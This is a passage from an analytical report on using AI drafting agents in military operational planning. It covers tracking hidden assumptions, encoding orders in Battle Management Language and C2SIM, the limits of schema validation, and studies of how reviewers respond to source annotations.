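5. It sends each marked record to the officer responsible, with the chain that led there. A Company's commander sees that the task depends on record 12, which depends on record 10, and that record 10 has failed.

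Record 11 gets no mark because it contains an "if" and remains true even if the assumption fails. The line in the intelligence annex leaves out the "if", so it no longer holds once the assumption fails.

A mark means that someone should look again, because a conclusion can still hold when an assumption fails. If the reserve had left at 0130, record 10 would still be false, but the reserve would arrive at 0430, ten minutes after the last vehicle had crossed. The recalculation in step 4 shows whether the conclusion still holds. Without it, officers would get the same alarm either way, and after a few harmless alarms they might stop reading them.

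A failure of record 14 spreads further. The first pass marks the rating and the one-vehicle limit, the second marks the crossing time and the overall conclusion, and the third marks A Company's task. The software can't recalculate any of these because a report of damage does not supply a new rating, so an engineer has to go and inspect the crossing.

Loops and missing links can both break the procedure. The battalion starts crossing at 0300 partly because the staff expects to beat the reserve, and the staff expects that partly because the crossing starts at 0300. If the drafter enters both links, the records form a loop, and the software has to keep a list of what it has already marked or it will follow the loop indefinitely. Missing links do more damage. If the drafting agent never recorded that the bridge's rating depends on the bridge's condition, a report of damage would leave the rating,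 the conclusion and A Company's task unmarked, so they would still look sound.

Before issuing the order, a staff can test for missing links by setting each load-bearing assumption to false in turn and reading whatever the software did not mark for anything that depends on it. In RAND's hedging step, planners also treat a merely plausible failure as certain and work out what they would do, so one rehearsal can serve both purposes.

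### Finding the assumptions nobody wrote down

Software can find one large group of hidden assumptions without a language model. Each source link stores the time its information describes. If that time is earlier than when the plan uses the fact, the plan assumes that the fact has not changed since. For the crossing, this rule would produce the assumption about the bridge and others about the reserve's position and the number of vehicles. The margins calculated earlier show that the vehicle count does not need watching.

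Other assumptions take judgement to find. Marshall suggests looking in the commander's intent, the key tasks, and the table of the commander's expected decisions. In one of the article's examples, a plan to evacuate civilians from a foreign country has troops collect them from designated points, which assumes that the civilians can get there. If they can't, the force may have to fetch them, which is a different operation. For each task in an order, a drafting agent could try to identify what has to be true for the task to work.

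It is uncertain how well current models would answer, and the military evidence so far consists of practitioners' accounts. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, students drafted American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. None of their proposals dealt with Taiwan, and the model's output never mentioned it. It was the lead facilitator who noticed the omission.

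Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative models cannot, by design, produce a consideration that their inputs do not suggest. One exercise cannot establish so broad a claim, and they call their evidence anecdotal. They used GPT-4o, which is several generations old, and their article does not mention any prompt that asked the model for missing considerations. A more modest conclusion is that a model working within a staff's framing of a problem may not question that framing unless someone asks it to.

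In the second exercise, the model introduced a hidden assumption of its own. A team planning a Pacific campaign asked Donovan for a recommendation, and the plan it returned ignored limits on resources, in effect assuming that the forces would be available. The players noticed only after thirty minutes, and even then one of them deferred to the model, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to work on a problem themselves before they put it to a model. For assumptions, that would mean officers write their own list before comparing it with the agent's.

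The mission analysis test described earlier is the closest measurement of how well a model finds the assumptions in its own draft. Models did worst in that test on judgements that no document stated, but those judgements concerned the situation, and a model might do better or worse with its own draft.

Comparing several drafts may work better than asking for a list of assumptions. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) reports on campaign planning at US Forces Japan, where planners mainly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The model kept producing coherent descriptions of the command's role, and each broke down at a different point. Because new versions were quick to produce, the planners could compare them and ask why each one failed. Denzel also says this speed lets staffs revisit their assumptions more often.

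A battalion could compare several AI drafts of its plan for the crossing. If one draft uses Bridge 4 and another sends the vehicles over by ferry, the difference shows that the first plan depends on the bridge. But drafts from one model may all have the reserve waiting until 0300, and the comparison would then not reveal any assumption behind that timing.

People find the task hard too. Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War* describes a planning group that gathered at a whiteboard to list facts and assumptions and felt it had "hit quicksand". The members could not agree on which facts mattered or which assumptions they needed. The officer in charge later wished the group had started with a prepared product to focus the discussion.

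Intelligence analysts learn an exercise called the key assumptions check, in which they list the assumptions behind a judgement and ask how each could be wrong. Few rigorous tests have examined whether it improves their judgements, and the evidence for Assumption-Based Planning comes largely from its developers. Dewar reports that a typical application of Assumption-Based Planning uncovers at least one or two load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions that the planners had never stated. In 2000, for example, a manufacturing company's plans turned out to depend on the economic boom continuing, which seemed to surprise the head of planning. The market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn.

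Dewar concedes that nobody can directly count the surprises the method has prevented. Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993 that following a single plan over time could not prove the method's worth unless a competing plan ran in parallel. They proposed a looser test, whether planners find the method useful, and judged it a success by that test. But planners may find a method useful even if it doesn't improve their plans. Dewar gives specific cases of structured checks turning up overlooked assumptions, so it is reasonable to believe that they do this, but it is unproven whether the resulting plans do better.

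Dewar's most practical technique takes very little effort. The planners show their list to someone who did not help write it and say that these are all the load-bearing assumptions they could think of. The newcomer will often add something obvious that the planners left out, and Dewar says that some of the most critical hidden assumptions come to light this way. The War College facilitator who noticed that Taiwan was missing from the students' papers was doing much the same thing. An officer from the neighbouring battalion could do it for the crossing in a few minutes.

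### Where the records go wrong

Any large plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, and Dewar observes that most are trivial, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. A dangerous one can go unnoticed among them. AI agents make this worse because an agent can list a hundred assumptions in a minute, and an officer would need five hours to spend three minutes on each. Denzel warns that models will add detail for as long as anyone asks, and that exhaustive plans "harden assumptions" when planners should expect the plan to change. A staff should keep a full record only for assumptions whose failure would change a task or a decision, and let software store the rest out of sight.

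An assumption can also stop being labeled as one when it passes to a lower headquarters. Under the joint planning doctrine that Marshall quotes, since revised, subordinate commanders were to treat a higher headquarters' assumptions as true unless they had proof to the contrary, but to challenge any that looked unrealistic. Staffs were to try to resolve all assumptions before issuing an order. Marine Corps University's *3-21 Assumptions*, a planning lesson, teaches that assumptions belong in operation plans and not in operation orders, because they become risks in execution.

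Leaving assumptions out of orders can erase the distinction between assumption and fact that the annotation is meant to preserve. Suppose the brigade's plan lists the assumption that the reserve does not start before 0300. The brigade's order omits the list and says only that the reserve will arrive no earlier than 0600. The battalion's drafting agent reads the order, records 0600 as a reported fact and links it to the right paragraph. The link works, the wording matches, and a second model confirms that the paragraph supports the claim. If the brigade then learns that the reserve has moved early, its software marks its own records, but it doesn't mark the battalion's 0600, which is linked only to a paragraph in a document.

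To prevent this, the order has to include the brigade's record number and label with the claim, and the battalion's agent has to copy both instead of classifying the sentence again. Where an order has no place for assumptions, the risk entry can point to the same record. NATO already has planners treat each assumption as a possible source of risk and check it against the risks they have identified. Staffs should also send their records up the chain of command. The Marine Corps lesson advises staffs to forward their assumptions to the higher headquarters, which then knows what risk the subordinate commander is accepting and may look into it. For example, the brigade might have its own recent photographs of Bridge 4.

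Sometimes nobody watches for the signs that an assumption is wrong. The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022), an article for Army officers, criticizes the many staffs that put away their running estimates, and the assumptions in them, after mission analysis. Marshall worries that doctrine encourages this by treating assumptions as a planning matter, so that staffs stop managing them once the order is issued.

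Software can reject a record whose "Who watches" field is empty, but it cannot provide the people or equipment to do the watching. If a battalion has one drone, it can watch the reserve's road or the bridge, and the commander must choose between them. NATO lets staffs nominate the information a commander most needs, but only the commander can approve the list. An agent may therefore propose a watcher, and if the commander has nobody to spare, the record should state that the commander has accepted the risk of leaving the assumption unwatched.

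Naming a watcher does not ensure that anyone is watching. If fog grounds the drone at midnight, the staff receives no reports of movement, just as it would if the reserve were still parked. The "Last checked" field shows whether the reserve has actually been observed. If it still shows Wednesday 2200 at 0130, the intelligence officer can see that the reserve could have been on the road for three and a half hours, longer than it needs to reach the bridge.

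## Writing orders in machine-readable form: Battle Management Language and C2SIM

In an example from the previous section, an assumption about the enemy reserve became a fact because the battalion's drafting agent had only an English sentence to read. If the brigade's order had arrived as data, with the unit, the time and the record number in separate fields, the agent could have copied all three. Armies have worked on such orders for about 25 years, mainly so that computer simulations could carry them out.

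### From free text to fixed slots

When a headquarters trains against a simulation, its staff writes orders in the same command system it would use on operations. Software can deliver the text of an order to the simulation, but the simulation cannot interpret it, so operators have to read the order and type in each move. Battle Management Language (BML), a family of formal languages for orders and reports, began in the early 2000s as an effort to remove that manual step.

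Ulrich Schade, a linguist at the German defence research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, and Michael Hieb of George Mason University published the best-known BML grammar in 2006. Biermann, Garcia and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-level Fusion of Hard and Soft Information*, call BML a controlled language, meaning one with a restricted vocabulary and fixed rules. The rules follow Lexical Functional Grammar, a theory from linguistics. In simplified form, the rule for a task is:

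Task → Verb Tasker Taskee (Affected | Action) Where Start-When (End-When) Why Label (Mod)*

The tasker gives the order and the taskee carries it out. Brackets mark optional slots, a vertical bar separates alternatives, and the star allows any number of modifiers. The verb determines whether the task needs an affected party, as attacking does but moving does not.

Here are two tasks from the river crossing. The taskee of the first is a column that groups all 80 vehicles, and the second has a new start time.

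| Slot | Crossing the river | Securing the approach |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | move | secure |
| Tasker | Battalion headquarters | Battalion headquarters |
| Taskee | Column | A Company |
| Where | Along the route over Bridge 4 | At the approach to Bridge 4 |
| Start-When | Thursday 0300 | Thursday 0130 |
| End-When | No later than Thursday 0420 | No later than Thursday 0230 |
| Why | To be across before the enemy reserve arrives | To enable T1 |
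| Label | T1 | T2 |

The Why slot of T2 contains the label T1, so if the battalion cancels the crossing, software can detect that A Company's task has lost its purpose. If the order were written in prose, an officer would have to notice this.

The verb comes from a closed list. "Move" is a safe choice for "cross the river", but a program that reads it gets only a route, without the load limits an engineer would think of.

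Most of the sixteen records behind the crossing have no place in these slots. The start time and A Company's task appear directly, the end time is the result of a calculation, and the vehicle count is part of the column's definition. The bridge's rating, the one-vehicle limit, the reserve's distance and speed, and the assumption that the reserve does not start before 0300 are missing. Even a grammatically perfect order contains the staff's conclusions without most of the reasons for them.

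### The certainty slot in reports

Schade and Hieb later extended the grammar to reports, and there they did make room for doubt. Each line of a report ends with a certainty slot and a label. According to Biermann and colleagues, the certainty slot has three parts:

| Part | Required? | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Yes | Reported as fact, as plausible, as uncertain, or indeterminate |
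| Information source | No | A type of source, such as direct observation, a refugee or a prisoner of war |
| Reliability | No | The letters A to F of the Admiralty code |

The patrol that saw the enemy reserve could mark its report as plausible, from direct observation, with reliability B. This is close to the separate fields for source and information recommended earlier, but it does not replace a source link. The information source gives only the kind of witness the reporter relied on, not a document or passage. A reporter can also omit the information source, because only credibility is compulsory. The four credibility values are coarser than the Admiralty code's six numbers, so "probably true" and "possibly true" would both most naturally become "plausible".

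Biermann and colleagues then convert the words into numbers that software can combine. Each credibility value gets a quarter of the scale from 0 to 1, and its number is roughly the middle of that quarter. "Reported as fact" becomes 0.875, "plausible" 0.625, "uncertain" 0.375 and "indeterminate" 0.125. Converting "indeterminate" to 0.125 repeats the mistake of ranking an Admiralty 6 below a 5, because a program will treat 0.125 as "probably false". The labels are also easy to confuse, and the paper at one point glosses the letter D as "unreliable", though its own list gives that meaning to E.

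Two other proposals in the paper are more useful. One is to set a threshold and defer any decision that depends on information below it. The other is to lower the numbers as information ages, at a rate that depends on the type of source. For the crossing, the rate should also depend on the subject. A soldier may have seen both the bridge and the enemy column directly, but six hours later the column could be 120 kilometres away.

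The older NATO data model, the Joint Consultation, Command and Control Information Exchange Data Model (JC3IEDM), had something similar, an entity called REPORTING-DATA for the source, quality and timing of reported information. The model set out what national command systems should store so that they could exchange it, and C-BML, the version of BML for coalitions, took much of its structure from JC3IEDM. *An Object-Oriented XML Schema for the MIP Joint Command, Control, and Consultation* (Gerz, Loaiza and Chaum) describes the XML version that became part of the JC3IEDM specification. So the idea of attaching evidence to military data is old, but the model's designers attached it to reports of what had happened and did not extend it to the reasoning behind a task.

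### How C2SIM is built

C-BML became a standard of the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO) in 2014. According to Pullen, Corner and colleagues in *Command and Control System to Simulation System Interoperation*, it supplied components for messages but left users to assemble them, dealt mostly with manoeuvre on land, and fitted poorly with the separate standard for setting up a simulated scenario. In September 2014 SISO formed a group to replace both standards with one. The group produced C2SIM, which SISO approved in 2020.

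The group began by drawing its data model as a set of diagrams. In 2017 it moved to an ontology, a formal description of classes of things, their properties and the relations between them. The ontology has three layers:

1. The core defines what any command organisation needs, including units, tasks, events, locations and the structure of messages. The designers meant it to suit police and emergency services as well as armies.
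2. The Standard Military Extension adds opposing sides, military symbol codes and a class for reporting observations.
3. The Land Operations Extension adds plans made up of phases. A phase can begin on an order, at a named event or when another phase ends.

A battalion could use the plan phases to make the crossing start when A Company finishes securing the approach. Software would then hold the column back if A Company were late. With a fixed start of 0300, the column would set off even if A Company had not finished.

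Each layer imports the one below and adds to it without altering it. A script then converts the combined ontology into an XML schema, according to the *C2SIM Specification* from TNO, a Dutch research organisation that maintains its own C2SIM software. XML is a text format that labels each piece of data with a tag, and an XML schema lists the permitted tags, their order, how many of each a message needs, and what form the contents must take. If the ontology requires a message to have exactly one of an item, the schema makes that item compulsory.

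A C2SIM message has a header and a body. The header identifies the sender, the receivers, the type of communication, the message and its conversation. The body of an order or report also names the sender and receiver as military actors, because the sender in the header is usually the computer transmitting the message rather than the commander giving the order. Orders contain tasks, and reports contain information such as a unit's position or an observation. The standard doesn't specify a format for the header's sender and receiver fields, so GMU C4I and Cyber Center's *C2SIM Server Reference Implementation Documentation* advises each coalition to agree on unique names in advance.

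Before any orders are sent, the connected systems go through an initialisation step. Each system submits the units and map graphics it holds to a server, which merges them into a single list and sends it to every system. An order can then refer to A Company by its identifier on that list, and software can check the order against the list as well as the schema.

### What validation catches

Schema validation automatically tests whether a message has the required fields in the permitted form. If the drafting agent left out the unit in T2, misspelled the code for "secure", or wrote a time with an hour of 25, validation would find the error in a fraction of a second. Tired people make such errors, and a reader can miss them.

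Other faults need a comparison with something outside the message.

| Fault in A Company's task | Schema validation | Comparison with the unit list and simple rules |
|---|---|---|
| No unit given | Caught | – |
| Verb code that is not on the list | Caught | – |
| Time with an hour of 25 | Caught | – |
| Well-formed identifier that belongs to no unit | Missed | Caught |
| End time earlier than start time | Missed | Caught |
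| B Company's identifier in place of A Company's | Missed | Missed |
| Coordinates of Bridge 3 in place of Bridge 4 | Missed | Missed |

The last two rows are the dangerous ones. Bridge 3 has real coordinates in the right format and B Company is a real unit on the list, so an order that sends the wrong company to the wrong bridge is still valid C2SIM, and the receiving software will carry it out.

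Time zones can cause a less obvious fault. Suppose the crossing takes place two hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and the agent copies A Company's deadline of 0230 into a field that expects UTC. The deadline becomes 0430 local time, ten minutes after the last vehicle has crossed. The order still passes validation because the format is correct. A rule that a supporting task must end before the task it supports begins would catch the error, unless the agent had shifted every time in the order by the same two hours.

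A simulation can test more than rules can, because it compares the plan with a model of the world instead of with other documents. This is the strongest argument for coded orders as an aid to review. If a staff runs the coded order and the simulated Bridge 4 takes one vehicle at a time, the column will finish at 0420 instead of the draft's 0400, and somebody will ask why. But the simulation will show this delay only if somebody has entered the one-vehicle limit in its terrain data, and an agent that missed the limit in the engineers' report could easily leave it out there too.

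Validation has also been looser in practice than the standard implies. In 2019 Pullen and colleagues reported that the reference server, which other developers used as a working example, skipped full validation because it would have limited throughput. The server checked only that messages were well formed, with tags that opened and closed properly, and that required elements were present. On that description, a misspelled verb code could have passed.

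The reference server's replies did not always match the schema either. HyssosTech, a company that publishes a C2SIM development kit, says that older servers sent responses containing elements absent from versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 of the published schema. The company had to supply an enlarged schema to read them. Its kit also automatically adds certain missing wrapper tags to outgoing messages, so the message sent may differ slightly from the one the drafter wrote. A staff that wants to rely on validation should therefore find out which checks run, against which version, and at what point. TNO uses the schema to validate messages in its own project, so full validation is feasible.

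### Where the evidence would go

The header of a C2SIM order identifies the sender, and the reference server logs every message exactly as it arrived, with the time and the submitter. After the crossing, an investigator could establish that the battalion's system sent T1 at 2200 on Wednesday, but the log would not show why anyone believed the column could be across by 0420.

Neither Pullen and colleagues nor TNO mentions a field for source, confidence or assumption when describing the standard, but their accounts are summaries, so the schema may still have one. The most likely place for a confidence field is the observation class in the military extension, because a reporter can be unsure of an observation. OpenC2SIM's *Welcome to the C2SIM Project Home* links to the schema file, which a developer can search to see whether it has any such field and whether that field belongs to reports or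 to tasks. A confidence field on observations would cover the patrol's sighting but not T1.

Adding evidence to tasks would require extending the standard, whose designers expected users to write extensions of their own. For the battalion's format, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. A developer creates a new ontology that imports the core and both existing extensions.
2. The developer adds a class for an evidence record, with properties for the claim, its kind, its source link, its likelihood, the basis for confidence and the other records on which it rests.
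3. The developer adds a property that connects a task to its evidence records and decides whether a task may have none or must have at least one.
4. The script produces a new schema, and every program that will read the messages needs new code to match.
5. If other nations are to use the extension, the SISO group that supports C2SIM reviews it for conflicts with the core and with other extensions.

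The first three steps might take a competent developer a few days. The fourth takes the most work, because a coalition's systems come from different companies and change at different speeds. If the evidence is optional, old orders remain valid under the new schema, but a system that still validates against the old schema will reject any new order containing a tag it does not recognise. Fraunhofer FKIE described similar trouble with JC3IEDM, where proposed changes arrived as Word documents, a small group of experts applied them by hand, and nobody tracked national extensions adequately.

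Requiring evidence would not guarantee its quality. Validation can check that the source field contains a document identifier in the right form, but a drafting agent will always be able to supply one. An agent required to produce a valid message might even attach the engineers' report to everything that mentions the bridge. Those messages would be falsely traceable, and passing validation could be mistaken for a check of their sources.

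Intermediate software might also remove the evidence. The reference server can translate orders between C2SIM and three older formats, and according to its documentation it translates "basic data". The older formats have no evidence records, so a translated order would probably arrive without them, and the receiving staff would have no sign that anything was missing.

A staff could instead keep the evidence in a separate file that refers to each task by its identifier. The order would then stay within the published schema, so every system could read it, and those with the right tool could open the file beside it. But if the battalion reissues T1 with a new identifier, the evidence still points to the old one, and a headquarters that forwards the order may forget to include the file. This still looks like the better way for a battalion or brigade to start, because it needs nobody else's agreement.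 The file could also cite coded reports by their identifiers, so that the patrol's sighting, the running estimate and the order can all be traced to the same message.

Biermann and colleagues contrast BML with Controlled English, a restricted form of English built for drawing logical inferences. BML presents information in a standard form and leaves the inference to other programs. A separate program would therefore have to read the coded order and the evidence together to mark the tasks that depend on a failed assumption, as described in the previous section.

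### Translating prose into code

Few officers will write coded tasks by hand, so software has to produce them. One way is to use a form or a map interface. Biermann and colleagues give the example of a guarded facility where a soldier on patrol sends BML reports from a tablet strapped to the forearm. Another way is to translate ordinary text automatically, which researchers were attempting well before today's language models. Biermann and colleagues cite work from 2009 that converted human intelligence reports into BML, and a 2010 method for producing uniform statements from reports written in different languages.

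Language models make this translation much easier to attempt. A developer gives the model the schema, the list of units and the draft order, and asks for the corresponding messages. The software can also block any output that would break the schema, but then every message passes validation, so the share of valid messages is useless as a measure of translation quality. In the source-tagging test by Wei and colleagues, models also nearly always kept to the required format but often filled it with the wrong content.

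A staff should therefore measure translation by meaning. It can have officers code past orders by hand and count how many slots the model fills the same way. It should also count the tasks the model left out and the tasks it added, because neither appears as a wrong slot. It should check especially for omissions in the execution paragraph, where tasks often appear inside long sentences about something else.

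Small error rates matter because an order has many slots. Suppose an order has 40 tasks with seven filled slots each, and the model gets each slot right 98% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that a whole task is right is

0.98⁷ = 0.868

so about five of the 40 tasks contain at least one error. The chance that the whole order is right is 0.98²⁸⁰, or about 0.4%. For a 90% chance of an order with no errors, the model would need to make fewer than one error in 2,600 slots. In practice errors cluster, because a model that misreads a unit's name will probably misread it every time, which makes a clean order more likely but a bad one worse.

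Some slots are also harder to fill than others. Unit names and times usually appear in the text, and a program can often match them to the prose. Verbs are harder, because English has many more than the list allows. "By", "at" and "not before" cause trouble too. If the model puts A Company's 0230 in the Start-When slot, every word in the message will still come from the order, but the company will begin to secure the approach when it should have finished, half an hour before the column arrives.

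The code also cannot express some sentences well. "Be prepared to cross at the alternative site" is an instruction with a condition. "Avoid becoming decisively engaged" limits how a company fights but doesn't tell it to do anything at a given time. The commander's intent is written so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan fails, and it depends on wording that no list of verbs contains. A model that has to produce a valid message may force such a sentence into the nearest permitted task or drop it.

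### Showing that the prose and the code agree

A coded order gives the staff a second document to check, because the commander signs the prose but the software acts on the code. If the prose sends A Company to Bridge 4 and the code sends it to Bridge 3, the company commander may read Bridge 4 in the order and see Bridge 3 on the vehicle's map display. Staffs have long compared orders with their annexes for contradictions, but those are both in English, and few officers can read XML.

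One answer is to turn the code back into English and put it beside the original. For T2, a simple template could print: "A Company secures the approach to Bridge 4, starting at 0130 and finishing no later than 0230, to enable the crossing." An officer can compare that with the draft in a few seconds. If a language model does the back-translation and has access to the original order, it may copy "Bridge 4" from the prose when the code contains Bridge 3, hiding the error the comparison is supposed to expose. A fixed template avoids this because it prints whatever values the code contains.

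The two texts will never match exactly. Biermann and colleagues concede that information converted into BML and back does not return unchanged, and they accept the loss in exchange for what other systems can contribute. A reviewer can therefore expect differences and has to tell the harmless ones from the harmful ones. Rendering "seize" as "secure" changes the task, though it might look like a variation in style. In US doctrine a unit seizes ground by force and secures it to prevent loss or damage from enemy action, so the company would prepare for the wrong task.

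Locations are easier to compare on a map. Software can draw the coded tasks as symbols over the planners' overlay, so that even a tired officer can quickly see when an arrow runs to the wrong bridge. Schema validation cannot catch this error. The map comparison helps less with times, and it does not show whether a correctly marked bridge can bear the load.

Checking the English version of an order against its C2SIM version takes 280 comparisons if the order has forty tasks with seven slots each, or about 47 minutes at ten seconds per comparison. If software matches the unit names, times and labels, and the officer compares only the verb, location and purpose, 120 comparisons remain, which take 20 minutes. That fits within a 23-hour planning cycle, but the officer also needs time to check whether the order is any good. The comparisons would not catch an error that appears in both versions.

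Staffs can avoid part of this work if planners enter tasks through a map or a form. The software can then store the code first and print the standard sentences from it, and the two agree as long as nobody edits the printed text. In one such tool, Sketch-Thru-Plan, planners draw and speak their plan, and HyssosTech's kit can display the tool's messages. Officers still have to write the intent and the concept of operations in their own words. If an editor changes "0230" to "0200" in the final document but not in the data behind it, the two will disagree. The software should therefore lock the generated sentences, or at least mark any that no longer match the data.

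AI agents tend to work the other way around, writing the prose first because they produce it so easily. An agent could be told to write the tasks as data, turn them into text with templates, and then draft the surrounding paragraphs. The officer would still need to check those paragraphs for stray instructions, such as a sentence in the concept of operations that sends the scouts across early but has no coded task behind it.

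### Versions and uses

Version 1.0.1 is the latest published schema, according to both OpenC2SIM and HyssosTech. A working version, 1.0.2, grew out of CWIX, NATO's annual interoperability trials. HyssosTech's kit, last updated in June 2025, is based on the 2024 trial. The working version renames some elements that control a session, so software written for 1.0.1 cannot read those messages without changes. HyssosTech keeps separate code for each version and lets the programmer choose. Anyone who adds evidence fields will have to maintain them across such changes.

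C2SIM is intended for more than training. TNO quotes a NATO group's vision of coalition members linking their networks, command systems and simulations "simply by turning them on and authenticating". OpenC2SIM offers interfaces for two simulation programs, VR-Forces and VBS3, and for SitaWare HQ, a commercial command system. TNO's *C2SIM-SERVER*, a successor to George Mason's reference server, passes messages between command systems, simulations, and robotic or autonomous systems. These are trial and development tools, and they are not evidence that any army issues its wartime orders in C2SIM.

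When an order goes to a robot, a coding error can be carried out before anyone notices it. In the facility that Biermann and colleagues imagine, acoustic sensors pick up a sound like wire cutters at the fence, and the system orders the nearest robot to go and look. No officer translates or reads the order first, so if the location is wrong, the robot goes to the wrong stretch of fence. A company commander ordered to secure Bridge 3 would probably look at the map, see the rest of the battalion heading for Bridge 4 and call headquarters. A robot with the same valid message would drive to Bridge 3, so the check that the code means what the staff intended has to happen before the message is sent.

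## What reviewers do with the annotations

Source links, confidence figures and coded tasks all leave the final judgement to an officer. There are two opposite predictions about what that officer will do with an annotated draft.

Annotations might lead reviewers to check more, because they make checking easier. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that treats reliance on AI as a matter of costs and benefits, in which people rely on a recommendation less when checking it takes less effort than doing the task themselves. Annotations might also lead reviewers to check less, because citations make a draft look as if it has already been checked. In the mathematical model in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reviewer who overrates the drafter checks less and lets more errors through. The paper tested its model on an AI reviewer, so it is not evidence about officers.

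Both effects can apply to the same claim. Suppose an officer thinks a claim has a 4% chance of being wrong, and correcting an error later would take the staff an hour. Checking the claim saves 0.04 × 60 = 2.4 minutes on average, which justifies opening a link if that takes one minute, but not a three-minute search. If seeing the link also lowers the officer's estimate to 1%, the expected saving drops to 0.6 minutes, and the officer will skip the check. A one-minute check is worthwhile only if the officer thinks the chance of error is at least 1 in 60.

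Experiments often cannot tell these effects apart because they measure only the outcome. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate three things that studies often conflate: whether users doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it anyway. For example, an officer can doubt the crossing time and still sign the order. Nearly all the studies in their review measured whether users acted on the answer, and few measured doubt directly.

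### The PaperTrail study

The user study of PaperTrail by Martin-Boyle and colleagues is the test closest to claim-by-claim annotation of staff work. They recruited 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, nearly all with advanced degrees. Each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on four papers about Mars exploration. One text compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against critical reviewers.

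Participants could question a chatbot about the papers as they edited. For one text they used an ordinary interface, in which clicking a highlighted sentence in the chatbot's answer opened the source passage. For the other they used PaperTrail, which split each answer into claims, matched them with evidence from the papers, and listed relevant claims that the answer had left out. Nobody worked without links, so the study lacks a baseline that a staff would need. The annotations were also only on the chatbot's answers, not on the text that participants had to correct.

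| Measure | Ordinary links | PaperTrail | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks on evidence features | 8.26 | 12.47 | 0.137 |

PaperTrail made the researchers more wary of the model, but they did not change its text any more than before. They also found the interface harder to use.

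Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer three explanations. Learning a new interface may have taken attention away from editing. PaperTrail may have made people doubt the model but reassured them about the system as a whole, since it appeared to expose errors. Or it may have made some people more trusting and others less, so the effects cancelled out on average. Participants' comments most strongly suggest a simpler cause, lack of time. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes for each text, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. One admitted reading none of the papers, and judged the AI's answers "close enough to complete the task at hand".

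The study is too small to settle whether people edited differently. With 26 people, each compared with themselves, it can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a modest change in editing.

The exclusions matter more for a headquarters. The researchers removed 12 of the 38 people who finished the study. Some had spent less than ten minutes on each task without touching the interface, some had typed nonsense, and some said the slow system had kept them from engaging. The researchers chose whom to exclude without looking at the main results, which is good practice in a test of an interface. But the exclusions removed people who had ignored the evidence altogether, and a staff needs to know how many of its officers will do the same.

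The reliance score also doesn't measure most of what a reviewer does. It counts the words a participant added, deleted or replaced, divides by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1, so an untouched draft scores 1. Correcting "0400" to "0420" in a 300-word crossing plan leaves the score above 0.99, although the reviewer has found the most important error. Rewriting a clumsy paragraph lowers the score much more. A reviewer who checks every claim and finds them all correct scores 1, the same as one who checks nothing. The score also excludes very common words, so changing "at 0230" to "by 0230" would probably not affect it.

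The study is good evidence that detailed annotation can make experts more doubtful, but weak evidence about whether they check more. It provides no evidence about whether they catch more errors, because nobody graded the edited texts or put known errors in the originals.

### Passages and explanations

In an Australian experiment, *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge AI-written answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant. The third saw a language model's explanation, with instructions saying that a different AI had checked the answer.

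| What the reviewer saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers judged correctly | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If exactly 30% of the answers are wrong, then

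share of wrong answers caught = (share judged correctly − share accepted + 0.3) / 0.6

The three groups look similar on overall accuracy, and the differences could be chance. But overall accuracy hides the more important failure, accepting wrong answers, because a reviewer who accepted every answer would still be right 70% of the time. If 20 of an order's 200 claims were wrong, the rates at which each group accepted wrong answers would leave about five errors in the order with the whole article, four with the paragraphs and 12 with the explanation.

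The group with explanations also trusted the AI that wrote the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 from the group with the whole article. But they rated their explanations no more trustworthy than the other groups rated the article or the paragraphs. The second AI's approval seems to have raised their trust in the first AI without their noticing.

The group given paragraphs did less well on answers that combined several pieces of information, such as a study's main finding. The group given the whole article was the most accurate on these answers, although its lead over the paragraph group could be chance. A staff should expect the same of links to single passages, which can establish the bridge's rating but not whether the battalion can cross before the enemy reserve arrives.

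Other studies also found that exact links make checking faster or easier. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlights the facts it uses in a question and the matching parts of its answer. The highlights cut people's checking time by nearly 25%, but they also made wrong answers look right. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, had a model write references to the fields of a data table into its text, and report that these made human checking easier. If "60 tonnes" in the draft pointed to a field called "weight without mine plough", an officer could see, without opening a document, that the figure excludes the plough.

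But a faster check can be less accurate. On the police records project described earlier, an engineer built a keyword search that cut journalists' review time to a seventh. According to Lin and colleagues, it also flagged many irrelevant passages and missed relevant ones.

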